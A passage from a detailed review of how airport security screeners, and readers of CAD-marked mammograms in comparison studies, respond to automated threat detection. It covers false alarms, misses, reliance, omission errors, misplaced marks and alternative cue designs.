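If false alarms harm the use of an aid more than misses do, an airport has a reason to raise the alarm threshold and accept a lower hit rate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) and Rice and McCarley (2011) found that they do. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, false alarms in these experiments lowered both compliance and reliance, whereas misses lowered only reliance. Rice and McCarley suggested that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, which produce no alarm.

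Wiczorek and colleagues objected that these aids made only one kind of error, which might have exaggerated the difference. They tested 60 students, who had two seconds to look for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits. Before each grid, a red or green signal indicated whether the digit was there. Two groups had the same PPV but different NPVs (.75 or .95), and two had the same NPV but different PPVs. The researchers gave a signal and feedback on every trial, so both kinds of error were equally visible.

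They measured how far each signal moved a participant's threshold, using the quantity

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A lower c means that the checker is more willing to say "threat". Compliance is c with no signal minus c after a red signal, and reliance is c after a green signal minus c with no signal. A value of zero for either measure means that the signal had no effect on c.

NPV made no difference to compliance, as Meyer's argument requires, but PPV did affect reliance. Participants relied on the green signal when PPV was .95 but did not rely on it at all when PPV was .75, although the green signal was right 90% of the time in both groups. Rice and McCarley's explanation, at least in its simple form, does not account for this result, because both kinds of error were equally visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so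 any evidence that the system is unreliable makes them reluctant to trust an all-clear.

Distrust lowered performance in every group. Participants with the best aids would have scored higher by copying the aids' signals, because the aids had a d' of 3.03 while the participants reached only 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second.

Other results contradict the asymmetry. In the first chemical plant experiment, participants let nearly all products without an alarm pass when NPV was .86 or higher, even when 90% of alarms were false. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, participants could check the system's output, and a few misses had a large effect. As NPV fell from .98 to .93, the share of silent trials that participants checked rose from almost zero to about 40%.

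The test closest to airport work is *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018). Participants screened simulated baggage alone or with an aid prone either to misses or to false alarms. The researchers suspected that people might agree with an aid whose bias matched their own, so they used a points system to make participants cautious, lenient or neutral. Participants reported threats faster with the miss-prone aid, whatever their own bias. But there was no general difference between the effects of the two kinds of error on speed or accuracy.

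McCarley co-authored both studies that found the asymmetry and also this attempt to replicate it, which did not succeed in general. The effect therefore seems to depend on the task and is too uncertain to justify a higher threshold by itself. Checkpoint staff hardly ever learn of a miss, so false alarms could still do more damage there, even if people treated both errors alike when they knew about both.

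### Remedies

Lowering the false alarm rate to 5% would spare passengers many searches, but it would not bring PPV near 50%. CASRA reported in 2021 that some multi-view machines with updated software had hit rates above 80% and false alarm rates below 10%. Airports and manufacturers expected CT machines to have false alarm rates below 5%. If 1% of images contain explosives, a detector with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a PPV of 14%. To reach 50% with the same hit rate, it would have to flag no more than about 0.8% of harmless bags.

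**Graded alarms** divide flags by how likely they are to be correct. Suppose the detector with 75% hits and 7% false alarms showed its strongest flags in red and the rest in amber. If red flags covered 50% of threats and 1% of harmless bags, amber flags would cover 25% of threats and 6% of harmless bags. At a prevalence of 3%, the PPV would be 61% for red and 11% for amber, compared with 25% for a single kind of flag. Screeners would have good reason to comply more with red flags, and probably would. But they might learn to dismiss amber flags, which here include a third of the threats the detector finds.

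Manzey and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that such "likelihood alarm systems" considerably improve decisions when people have no other source of information. Screeners also have the image, so the gain at a checkpoint could be smaller.

**Access to verifying information** has stronger experimental support. In the second chemical plant experiment, 80 students could check any alarm by opening a display that always showed correctly whether it was true. Each check took about eight seconds away from their arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when 90% of alarms were false (a PPV of .1), no participant ignored more than 90% of them, and most checked nearly every one. Participants responded correctly to 98% of the alarms at that PPV, compared with 82% at a PPV of .7, where they more often obeyed without checking.

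The checks took time from other work. At PPVs of .5 or less, participants completed about 61 arithmetic tasks, compared with 75 in the first experiment. When the researchers made each check last about 14 seconds, 60 new participants checked only slightly less. Adding a third task reduced checking more. Among another 60 participants, the 12 whose alarms had a PPV of .1 ignored most of them, and three of those 12 ignored more than 90%. People who can verify an alarm will therefore usually do so if they are not too busy.

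A screener who looks at an X-ray image is also checking an alarm, but the image does not always show whether the alarm is true. This may explain why the airport screeners ignored so many true alarms on bare explosives even though they could inspect every frame. The equivalent of the students' display is a secondary search, which takes minutes and requires another member of staff.

Training might help screeners learn more from the image itself. But the US National Academies warned in a report on explosives detection equipment that training operators afterwards cannot fix a system's inherent flaws.

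**Clear instructions** take the decision away from the screener. Hügli and colleagues recommend them whenever PPV is below .5, and CASRA specifies that screeners should send every flagged bag to secondary search. Manzey and colleagues call for binding orders where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. They give the example of airline pilots, who must follow the collision warning system even when they doubt an alarm.

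A PPV of .5 is the cost rule's threshold for searching only if a miss is as bad as a needless search. For explosives, searching is worthwhile at PPVs far below .5. The figure matters for behaviour because, at PPVs of .5 and below, many of the students began to ignore alarms that they could not check.

The evidence for instructions is less direct than for verification, because neither the screener experiment nor the chemical plant experiments compared people with and without such an instruction. Sterchi and colleagues showed that screeners reject more bags when told to, but their instruction concerned unfamiliar objects, not frames. Screeners could also become less compliant if supervisors care more about the length of the queue, a risk that automated decision avoids.

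CASRA considers it impractical to send 20% of all bags to secondary search, but cites simulations in which a checkpoint could resolve alarms on 5% of bags by trace detection or manual search without extra staff. If a detector flags one harmless bag in five, an airport that searches every flagged bag needs more staff or has to accept longer queues.

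## Threats the software did not mark

Sending every flagged bag to secondary search does nothing about the threats that the software leaves unmarked. For those, a checkpoint depends on its screeners. The argument that a human checker protects against the software's misses has four premises:

1. The checker looks at the region that contains the threat, although no frame surrounds it.
2. The checker keeps searching until that happens.
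3. On looking at the threat, the checker can recognise what the software could not.
4. The checker has enough time to do this and stop the bag.

All four conditions have to hold for the same bag. If each held for 80% of unmarked threats, independently of the others, the checker would catch about 41% of them (0.8⁴).

### Reliance, complacency, automation bias and omission errors

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) measures reliance on the absence of a flag as the share of unflagged images that a screener clears. Even a perfect screener would show high reliance by this measure, because nearly all unflagged bags are harmless and should be cleared.

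Complacency means that the screener hardly monitors the image because the software is usually right. Automation bias means relying on the software's output instead of examining the image oneself. It can also affect an attentive screener, who may notice a doubtful object but clear the bag because the software did not frame it.

An omission error occurs when a screener misses a threat because the software did not flag it. A missed threat therefore counts only if the same screener would have found it without the software. Suppose 50 of 100 screeners miss a threat when they inspect a bag without software, and 60 of 100 miss it when they use software that does not flag it. Only about ten of the 60 misses are omission errors, and researchers cannot tell which ten. They can estimate the number only by having a group inspect the same images without the software.

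Huegli and colleagues use a looser definition of omission error, which includes every bomb that the software did not frame and the screener missed. This definition affects how to interpret their results, which are the most direct evidence on professional screeners.

### Bombs in electronic devices

Many airports bought multi-view explosives detectors so that passengers could leave laptops and other electronics in their bags. This speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to read. Huegli and colleagues randomly assigned 100 certified screeners at one international airport to three groups, and analysed the data of 98 because two had accidentally received the same participant number. The first group had no software and saw electronics in separate trays, as at some airports today. The second had an explosives detector and saw electronics in trays. The third had the detector and saw electronics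 inside bags.

Each screener judged 384 images, with two views of each bag or tray and 15 seconds to decide. Bombs, guns and knives, always built into an electronic device, appeared in 16 images each, so 4.2% of the images contained a bomb. The simulated detector framed 12 of the 16 bombs (75%) but no guns or knives. It also placed a frame in 34 of the 368 images without a bomb (9%).

| With the detector | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
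|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs found | 58% | 46% |
| Unmarked bombs found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found (weighted average) | 54% | 39% |
| Marked harmless images rejected | 13% | 8% |
| Unmarked harmless images rejected | 9% | 3% |

The detector alone marked 75% of the bombs, considerably more than screeners found when using it. With electronics in trays, the average screener cleared five of the 12 marked bombs and found 1.6 of the four unmarked ones. With electronics in bags, the average screener cleared 6.5 marked bombs and found 0.7 unmarked ones. Screeners therefore missed more bombs by dismissing alarms, an instance of the cry-wolf effect, than by overlooking bombs the software had not marked.

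Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most of the unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the detector, but the data support a weaker claim. In trays, the aided group found 54% of the bombs and the unaided group found significantly fewer, so the unaided group missed more than 46%. The aided group missed 60% of the unmarked bombs. If those four bombs were about as hard to see as the other 12, the absence of a mark can explain at most 14 of those 60 percentage points, and most of the screeners who missed an unmarked bomb would have missed it anyway. There was no unaided group for electronics in bags, so nobody knows how much of the 82% miss rate was due to the absence of a mark.

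Rejections of harmless unmarked images also fell, from 9% to 3%, so the drop from 40% to 18% does not necessarily mean that screeners saw less. The corresponding d' values are nearly the same, at 1.1 for trays and 1.0 for bags. These are rough figures calculated from group averages, but they suggest that the screeners mainly raised their threshold for rejecting an image. Huegli and colleagues also note that screeners were more willing to call an image suspicious when the electronics lay in trays.

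Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs, two in each of two kinds of device, and the miss rate differed by 23 percentage points between the kinds. The published 95% intervals (54–66% for trays and 76–89% for bags) describe how much screeners vary and give little indication of how the results would change with four other bombs.

All 34 false alarms were on the 48 images of harmless electronics, so the detector framed 71% of harmless devices and 75% of devices with a bomb. Excluding the devices with guns and knives, 12 of 46 framed devices (26%) contained a bomb, as did 4 of 18 unframed ones (22%). The absence of a frame was therefore almost no evidence that a device was free of a bomb. But the researchers had told the screeners only the overall hit and false alarm rates, which made it seem like good evidence. Relying on the detector was reasonable given those rates, and a real detector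 with fewer false alarms on electronics would deserve more reliance.

Screeners showed little sign of complacency. They cleared unmarked harmless images more often than unmarked bombs (97% against 82% for bags), so they were still examining the images. The detector did not affect how long they spent on harmless images. Their answers to a 12-item trust questionnaire did not correlate significantly with their reliance on the detector, so a supervisor probably could not identify who relies on it too much by asking screeners how far they trust it.

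The most encouraging results were for guns and knives. The explosives detector never marked them, yet the screeners who worked with it found them as well as the unaided group did, and everyone found guns very well. The lack of a mark did not stop the screeners from searching. However, they knew that an explosives detector does not detect guns, so an unmarked image gave them no reason to think there was none. An APIDS does detect guns, and screeners may well be less careful when it marks nothing.

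The same research group later ran an experiment on miscues in which screeners found most of the unmarked bombs, so the high miss rates from 2022 should not be taken as typical of every bomb that a detector overlooks.

### Whether checkers look at unmarked regions

Eye tracking can show at which stage a search fails. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes failures of guidance, where the searcher looks at the threat late or never, from failures of decision, where the searcher looks straight at it but does not recognise it.

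Screeners often fail to look at threats even when no software is marking the images. In the experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, screeners looked at the threat in fewer than three-quarters of the images. Practice may not help much. Donnelly and colleagues describe an early study in which practice made people much better at identifying threats they had looked at, but no more likely to look at them.

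Searching for several things at once makes screening harder. The standard colours show most explosives in orange and metal weapons in blue or black. People who search for a single colour rarely look at objects of other colours. When they search for two, they start to look at objects that match neither, which wastes time.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, tracked the eyes of untrained people as they searched noisy images for a target. CAD is the radiologists' term for software that marks suspicious regions. In the first of two experiments, marks showing where a target might be improved overall performance, but participants missed unmarked targets more often than they did without CAD. In the second, marks gave information about what an object was, and neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt performance. In both, people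 with marks looked at a smaller part of the image.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi and colleagues gave 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, to 20 professional readers with CAD and 19 others without it. They chose the cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. The readers with CAD found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest where the software had failed to mark the cancer correctly. The study can be used to estimate omission errors because it included an unaided group. It can't show how often such errors occur in practice, because software that fails on half of all cancers would be unusually bad.

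Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, summarise a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with software support spent longer on the lesions, covered less of the breast and were more accurate. Looking at less of an image is thus not always harmful. If the software is good, the skipped regions contain little, and the reader has more time for the suspicious ones. The harm occurs in the rare case where a skipped region contains a lesion. Matsumoto and colleagues obtained different results in their own eye-tracking pilot study of 180 chest X-rays, where the software's marks had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, but the pilot is weak evidence because it included only three radiologists.

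CASRA has run the corresponding experiment with airport security officers, recording their eye movements with and without APIDS, including how long they fixate on threats. In mid-2026 it had yet to share the findings, which it promised to do once it had analysed the data. For now, the claim that frames narrow a screener's search of a bag rests mostly on studies of letter search and mammogram reading.

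### When checkers stop searching

A screener who has not looked at the threat may still find it by searching longer. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) examined whether marks make people stop searching too soon in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*. They analysed data from 163 participants, most recruited online, who looked for a rotated T among rotated Ls on a background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T.

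Participants who saw no marks found 63% of the Ts. A second group saw a red circle in every image that contained a T. The circle surrounded the T in 75% of these images and an L in the other 25%. This group found 89% of the circled Ts but only 42% of those outside the circle. A third group, whose circles were right only 25% of the time, found 62% of the Ts outside them, almost the same as the group without marks.

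People evidently learn how good the marks are and sensibly adjust their search. The drawback for a buyer is that a more accurate detector, while leaving fewer threats unmarked, makes checkers more likely to miss those that remain. The accurate marks were still worth having overall, since the second group found 78% of all Ts.

In this experiment, every image that contained a T also contained a circle, so the 42% applies only to threats outside a misplaced mark. It does not cover threats in an image with no marks, which is the more usual situation when an explosives detector fails.

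Evidence on what happens when the software marks nothing comes from novices who searched mammograms. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that in earlier experiments by her group, misses rose sharply both when the software marked the wrong place and when it left a cancer unmarked. She attributes this to over-reliance on the software.

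Even reviewers who don't trust the software may miss threats it did not mark, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar cites a laboratory study in which searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target.

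Threats are rarer among the images a detector leaves unmarked than among all images. In the 2022 screener experiment, 4.2% of all images contained a bomb, but only 1.2% of the unmarked ones did (4 of 338). If screeners search unmarked images less thoroughly because they rarely find bombs there, the additional bombs they miss are omission errors under the strict definition, even if the screeners have no opinion of the software.

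Telling screeners to search the whole image may not help much, because people remember poorly where they have already looked. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* cites a study in which people examined a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark the places they had looked at. They did no better than if they had guessed. A screener may therefore believe he has searched the whole bag when he has missed a corner of it.

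### Whether checkers can recognise what the software missed

Suppose the software misses 25% of bombs and the screener misses 50%. If their failures are independent, 12.5% of bombs get past both. But if the software mainly misses bombs that the screener also finds difficult, and the screener misses 90% of the bombs the software missed, then 22.5% get past both, which is only slightly better than the software alone.

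Whether a screener and the software complement each other depends on why the software missed the threat. If an explosives detector misses a bomb because the material gives an unusual reading, a trained screener may still recognise the bomb by its components.

Overlap, by contrast, hinders both the software, by mixing its readings, and the screener, who has to work out which outlines belong together. In experiments by Donnelly and colleagues, people more often failed to look at the target as overlap increased, and more often failed to identify it when they did look. With transparent objects, as in X-ray images, they also took longer because they had to consider several ways of grouping what they saw.

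Bombs built into electronics combine these difficulties, since the device hides the components that screeners learn to look for. Huegli and colleagues say this is why their screeners found fewer bombs than screeners in earlier experiments did. The screeners were weakest where a backup was most needed, so the third premise probably accounts for many of the misses that the researchers attribute to reliance.

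Marks may also affect how screeners judge an object they have found. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* separates the search for a mass from the decision about whether it is cancer. In its first experiment, participants more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place. The same laboratory has found this effect in some experiments and not in others, so it is uncertain. If it is real, a screener could look directly at a threat and dismiss it partly because the software marked somewhere else.

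### The time available

Stopping a suspicious bag takes one click, so at an airport the fourth premise is mostly about having time to search. Search times vary between airports, but Donnelly and colleagues report that screeners often take only about six seconds per image, in a busy hall with passengers worried about their flights. The stricter instruction that Sterchi and colleagues tested added more than four seconds per harmless bag. A search thorough enough to make up for the software's misses would presumably add a similar amount of time to every unmarked bag.

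New scanners may not relieve this pressure. Donnelly and colleagues suspect that a screener who follows one suspicious object through the slices of a CT image may overlook another that appears in a later slice.

Attention also declines over a shift. European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after 20 minutes of continuous screening. CASRA's *September 2024 publication on remote versus local cabin baggage screening* compares screeners at the lane with screeners who view the images remotely. Remote screeners detected more prohibited items but took longer. In both settings, detection fell with time on task, and more steeply under a high workload. Screeners are therefore less likely to notice an unmarked threat late in a busy session.

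### What carries over from radiology

Radiologists and security screeners share the same visual abilities and the same limited memory for where they have looked. Both search for rare targets with software that draws frames around regions of the image. It is reasonable to expect the effects seen in radiology to run in the same direction in security screening, where marks would help screeners find the threats they cover but make them more likely to miss some of the unmarked ones.

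The effects may differ in size between mammography and bag screening. A mammogram shows a familiar structure, and the reader looks for a departure from it. Bags have no standard layout, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, so a screener has few expectations about where a threat might be. A frame could attract more attention than it does on a mammogram because the screener has little else to guide the search. It could also matter less, since screeners look for several kinds of threat and know that the software covers only some of them. Existing studies don't show which of these two influences is stronger.

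The participants also differ from professional screeners. Most of the experiments with marks tested students or people recruited online, who had a few minutes of practice. In Kunar's second experiment, the first look at a mammogram lasted about 1.3 seconds on average. Professional screeners search for longer and have more to lose from a miss. But they also see far more harmless images, which could make them stop searching sooner. A cancer that a reader overlooks may be found at a later examination, which rarely happens with a threat that a screener missed.

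### Deciding before the marks appear

If marks distort the search, one remedy is human-first review, in which the checker searches the image and makes a first decision before seeing the marks, then confirms or changes that decision. According to Kunar, the US Food and Drug Administration already requires readers of mammograms to look at the image unaided before they look at it with CAD.

Kunar compared the two orders with 20 untrained participants, who each searched 1,000 mammograms in both conditions. Of these mammograms, 100 contained a cancer. The software marked the cancer in 60 of them, marked a different place in 20, and marked nothing in the other 20.

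Participants missed 21% of the cancers with human-first review and 29% when the marks appeared immediately, with no significant difference in false alarms. But the improvement came from the images with a misplaced mark. The difference for cancers in images without any mark could have been due to chance, and human-first review was worse for correctly marked cancers, with 11% missed instead of 6%. Kunar suggests that people who had already decided an image showed no cancer kept to that decision even when the mark was right.

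Response times help explain why the second view did not help with images the software left unmarked. The second decision took about half a second, which is too short for a new search. A mark gives the checker something to reconsider, but without one the second view contains nothing new, and the checker repeats the first answer.

Checkers who know that the software's marks will follow may also search less thoroughly at first, treating the marks as a safety net. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this with 52 non-experts, who searched synthetic images for small clusters that imitated signs of breast cancer. Before the marks appeared, participants covered significantly less of the image than when they expected no marks. They still found about as many of the targets that the software later left unmarked.

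Human-first review looks like a poor fit for an explosives detector. Suppose the software correctly marks 75 of 100 threats and leaves the other 25 in images with no frame. If screeners behaved like Kunar's participants, human-first review would make them miss about four more of the marked threats (5% of 75) and would not reliably help them find more of the unmarked ones. It would do better with a detector that often frames the wrong object in a bag that contains a threat. None of these experiments used professional screeners or images of bags, so an airport would have to test the procedure before relying on either prediction.

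Making the marks optional does not solve the problem. In Kunar's other experiment, participants could view the marks after their first decision but did so for only 34% of the images. They raised fewer false alarms than people who always saw the marks (17% versus 30%) but missed more cancers (32% versus 26%).

Warning screeners about the software's failures takes less work than adding a second decision on every bag. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found in experiments that a mild description of CAD's drawbacks had no effect, while a stronger warning reduced over-reliance. A warning for screeners would need to include the kinds of threat the detector tends to miss. The screeners in the 2022 study were given the detector's overall hit rate, but they could not learn from it how little the absence of a mark meant for electronics.

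## Marks in the wrong place, and how much a mark should say

A miscue is a flag on a harmless region of an image that contains a threat elsewhere. For example, a detector may miss a threat but flag a harmless item in the same bag.

Suppose an explosives detector frames a harmless item in a bag that also contains a knife. This miscue is the same software error as an ordinary false alarm, because the detector compares materials with its stored ranges and ignores what else is in the bag. A screener who sees that the frame is wrong can safely clear a harmless bag, but clearing this one for the same reason lets the knife through. The frame can also distract the screener from the search, a risk that is absent when the software marks nothing.

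### How a wrong frame can hide a threat

One explanation is that a bright frame draws attention away from the rest of the image. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis from Flinders University, found that people who saw cues missed a visible object more often than people who saw none. Cues relevant to the task narrowed attention to the places they marked, while irrelevant cues mainly added clutter.

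The other explanation is that people stop searching once they have examined something suspicious. A searcher who finds one target often misses a second, and Huegli and colleagues note that this happens more often when the second looks unlike the first. A miscue might have the same effect if the screener feels that inspecting the framed object is enough.

Eye tracking can help separate the two. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, asked people to look for faults in pictures of chocolate moulds, each with 81 bars. In the second of two experiments, 30 participants had five seconds per picture to find a small crack. They always saw a text message beforehand stating whether the software had classified the chocolate as faulty. In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed crack, but in some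 pictures it surrounded an intact bar while the crack was elsewhere.

With a misplaced box, participants missed 54% of the cracks, compared with 29% when they had only the text message. They spent 1.6 seconds on the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and looked at the crack in 54% of the pictures instead of 75%. The rise in misses (25 percentage points) is close to the rise in pictures where they never looked at the crack (21 points), so most of the extra misses probably occurred because they didn't look at it. Participants answered after about 2.9 seconds on average, well before the deadline, which suggests that they chose to stop searching.

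They spent less time on the rest of the mould and more time inspecting the box, so their total response time hardly changed. Similar response times therefore do not show that a misplaced box did not disrupt the search.

### Miscues at a simulated checkpoint

Huegli and colleagues tested 112 certified screeners at one international airport and analysed the data of 99. They excluded seven for unusually low detection rates and six for incomplete trials. Each screener judged 534 colour images, of which 64 contained a complete bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The simulated explosives detector framed 48 of the bombs (75%) and placed 32 wrong frames, which is 7% of the images without a bomb. The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups, which differed only in where the wrong frames appeared:

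| Group | Wrong frames on harmless bags | Wrong frames on bags with a gun or knife | Framed bags that contained any threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Both kinds of error | 16 | 16 | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Miscues only | 0 | 32 | 80 of 80 (100%) |

In the first group, no gun or knife image had a frame, so the comparison shows how a misplaced frame differs from silence.

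Both groups with miscues found significantly fewer knives than the group without them, by about 8 percentage points. Miscues had no clear effect on the detection of guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. The miscues-only group found guns about as well as the group without miscues, although the group with both kinds of error found fewer. The groups did not differ significantly in response times or in how many harmless bags they rejected.

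The 8 points are an average over all 32 knife images, but only 16 of these had a misplaced frame in the miscues-only group and 8 in the mixed group. If screeners did equally well on the other knife images, a misplaced frame lowered the chance of finding the knife by about 16 points in the miscues-only group and 32 in the mixed group.

Huegli and colleagues attribute the mixed group's difficulty to the inconsistency of the errors. In the miscues-only group, a wrong frame always meant that the bag contained a gun or knife, and screeners may have learned this during 66 practice images with feedback. Screeners using a real explosives detector can't rely on this clue, because most of its false alarms are on harmless bags, so the mixed group is more realistic. But the mixed group also had the lowest hit rate for bombs, even though it saw no miscues on them. That difference was small enough to be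 chance, but the group could have happened to include weaker screeners, which would explain part of its poor result.

Miscues would be much rarer at a checkpoint than in the experiment. If a detector frames the wrong area in 7% of bags that contain a knife, and each wrong frame lowers the chance of finding the knife by 16 to 32 percentage points, screeners would miss one or two more knives in every 100. With a false alarm rate of 20%, they would miss three to six more.

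### The case against complacency

Screeners in all three groups found 90–93% of the bombs. Even if they found all 48 framed bombs, they must have found at least 60–72% of the 16 unframed ones. In the 2022 experiment with bombs in electronic devices, screeners found only 18–40% of the unmarked bombs. The bombs in the later experiment were complete devices with wires and other components that screeners learn to recognise.

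Huegli and colleagues argue that their screeners were not complacent. The screeners followed correct frames far more often than wrong ones, so they were evidently checking the frames. The miscues-only group followed wrong frames less often than the other two groups, which suggests it had adapted to the errors. The researchers add that nobody can become complacent about a system if only 48 of its 80 alarms are correct.

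The first argument is sound for the framed objects. The second is weaker because of how the researchers measured compliance. They counted a screener as complying if he or she rejected the bag and clicked on the framed object. On a miscue image, a screener who spotted the knife would click on the knife instead, which counted as not complying. Harmless bags had no knife to click on, so the miscues-only group could have complied less without being more sceptical of the frames.

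The third argument concerns alarms, but complacency would mostly affect bags without a frame. The detector was usually right when it drew no frame, since 438 of the 454 unframed images contained no bomb. The better evidence against complacency is that screeners found most of the bombs in the unframed images. However, no group worked without the software, so it is unclear whether screeners would have found more unaided.

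### What the experiment leaves open

The main limitation is that 24% of the images contained a threat, compared with about 2–4% at airports, including simulated threats. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at airports. But with mammograms, rarer targets made misplaced marks more harmful in one experiment but not in another.

The screeners also all came from one airport. The researchers did not track their eyes, so the experiment cannot show whether they overlooked the knives or looked at them without recognising them. The hit rate counted a knife only if the screener clicked on it, but at a checkpoint, a screener who rejects a bag because of a misplaced frame still sends it to secondary search, where a colleague may find the knife. The researchers recommend sending every alarmed bag to secondary search, which would give a colleague that chance with every alarm.

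### Why other experiments found larger effects

According to Huegli and colleagues, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) found that students searching greyscale baggage images for knives missed most of the knives in images with a miscue. Several differences could explain why the professionals did so much better. They were trained, and the colours in their images make prohibited items easier to find. In addition, their detector was meant to find explosives, so a frame had no direct bearing on whether the bag contained a knife. The students' aid was meant to find knives, so they may have relied on a wrong frame to decide whether there was one in the bag.

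Students also miss many threats when there are no wrong frames to mislead them. In a later experiment with greyscale images, described below, unaided students correctly located only 42% of guns and knives. The images were different, but the result suggests that the wrong frames did not cause all the students' misses.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) give figures for misplaced and missing marks in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. The participants were non-specialists who had learned to recognise the masses for the experiment, although Huegli and colleagues describe them as radiologists. In two of the experiments, 24 participants each viewed 5,000 mammograms, 2% of which contained a cancer. The software marked the cancer in 60 of these 100 images, marked the wrong place in 20, and marked nothing in 20.

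| Cancers missed | Correct mark | Misplaced mark | No mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same cancer | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| One of four cancers, with benign masses also present in other images | 3% | 24% | 16% |

When participants always searched for the same cancer, a misplaced mark was better than none. One likely reason is that a marked image was more likely to contain a cancer, wherever the mark was. About one marked image in 16 contained one, compared with one unmarked image in 188. Participants also took slightly longer over harmless images with a mark than over those without, so the mark may have encouraged them to keep searching. An explosives detector's frame would not help people find knives in this way unless bags with knives happened to set off the detector more often.

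In the experiment with several kinds of mass, the marks were about as informative, but a misplaced mark was worse than none. The miss rates probably understate the harm. Participants reported a mass in 47% of the mass-free images with a mark and 32% of those without. They reported whether a mass was present and, if so, whether it was cancerous or benign, but did not point to it, so someone who mistook the marked tissue for a mass received credit for detecting a cancer elsewhere in the image. Performance measured by d', which accounts for false alarms, was about 0.8 with a misplaced mark and 1.4 without a mark, compared with 3.0 and 2.7 for the single cancer. These figures are rough, since they are calculated from group averages, but they suggest that a misplaced mark does most harm when targets are varied and hard to tell from their surroundings. The airport results fit this pattern, with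 an effect on knives but no clear effect on guns.

The effect of prevalence also differed between the two experiments. When the researchers raised the share of images with a target to 50%, misses after a misplaced mark fell from 15% to about 3% for the single cancer but stayed at about 25% for the varied cancers.

### A frame or an alert without a location

A direct cue shows where the suspected threat is, usually with a frame. An indirect cue indicates that the image may contain a threat, but not where. Indirect cues cannot draw attention to the wrong object, so they might seem the obvious remedy for miscues.

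In the experiment with chocolate moulds, participants who received only a text message missed 33% of the cracks that the software had correctly detected, although 85% of the messages reporting a fault were true. A correctly placed box reduced the misses to 2%. Across all pictures, boxes reduced the error rate from 24% to 12.5% and the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds.

In pictures where the software had detected a crack, a correctly placed box prevented 31 misses per 100 and a misplaced one added 25. By a rough estimate, boxes therefore reduce misses overall if more than about 45% are in the right place, and 82% were in the experiment.

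This calculation assumes that the software looks for every kind of target. At a checkpoint, an explosives detector's frames can help screeners find bombs but can only distract them from knives. An airport has to weigh the two effects, and may accept missing one or two more knives in every 100 if the frames greatly improve the detection of explosives. Adding a second system that marks knives would change the trade-off again.

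Marking the wrong location can also make people doubt a correct alert. In the pictures with a misplaced box, the text message was true, so anyone who believed it would have answered correctly. Müller and colleagues conclude that participants checked the box, found an intact bar, and discounted the alert without searching thoroughly for another cause.

Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, compared direct and indirect cues in a luggage screening task. The direct cue was a green circle around the suspected target, and the indirect cue was a green border around the whole image. Participants made better use of the circle. They also performed better when the circle was more reliable, whereas a more reliable border hardly helped. After the cues were removed, people who had used one performed better than people who had never had one, and the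 advantage was greatest for those who had used the more reliable circle. They had spent more time looking at the targets, which may have taught them what to look for.

The form of a direct cue also affects what people find. Müller and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which full circles around suspected tumours helped people find the targets inside them more than broken circles or a pair of bars did, but made them worse at finding targets outside. A designer could choose a weaker mark to reduce the harm from miscues, but correct marks would then help less.

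A heat map, unlike a frame, colours the regions that most influenced an image classifier. A separate algorithm often calculates the map, and different algorithms can produce very different maps for the same decision, so a map can point to the wrong place even when the classifier is right. It may also cover the object that the checker needs to inspect. Müller and colleagues used boxes partly to avoid this problem, so their error rates may not apply to heat maps.

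Patterson and Kunar (2024) varied yes-or-no recommendations for mammograms in *The message matters* and found that changing an alert can affect detection even when the alert gives no location. Software can also withhold its marks until the reader clicks on a region, as in a small study described in AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*. This prevents a wrong mark from drawing the reader's eye before they have found something suspicious, but the software cannot help with a region the reader never considers.

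### Letting the checker choose

An adaptable aid lets its user decide how much information to receive. *Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018) compared direct, indirect and adaptable aids for baggage screening, each with low and high reliability. Müller and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that highly reliable direct cues typically work better than indirect cues or none, while less reliable ones may not help.

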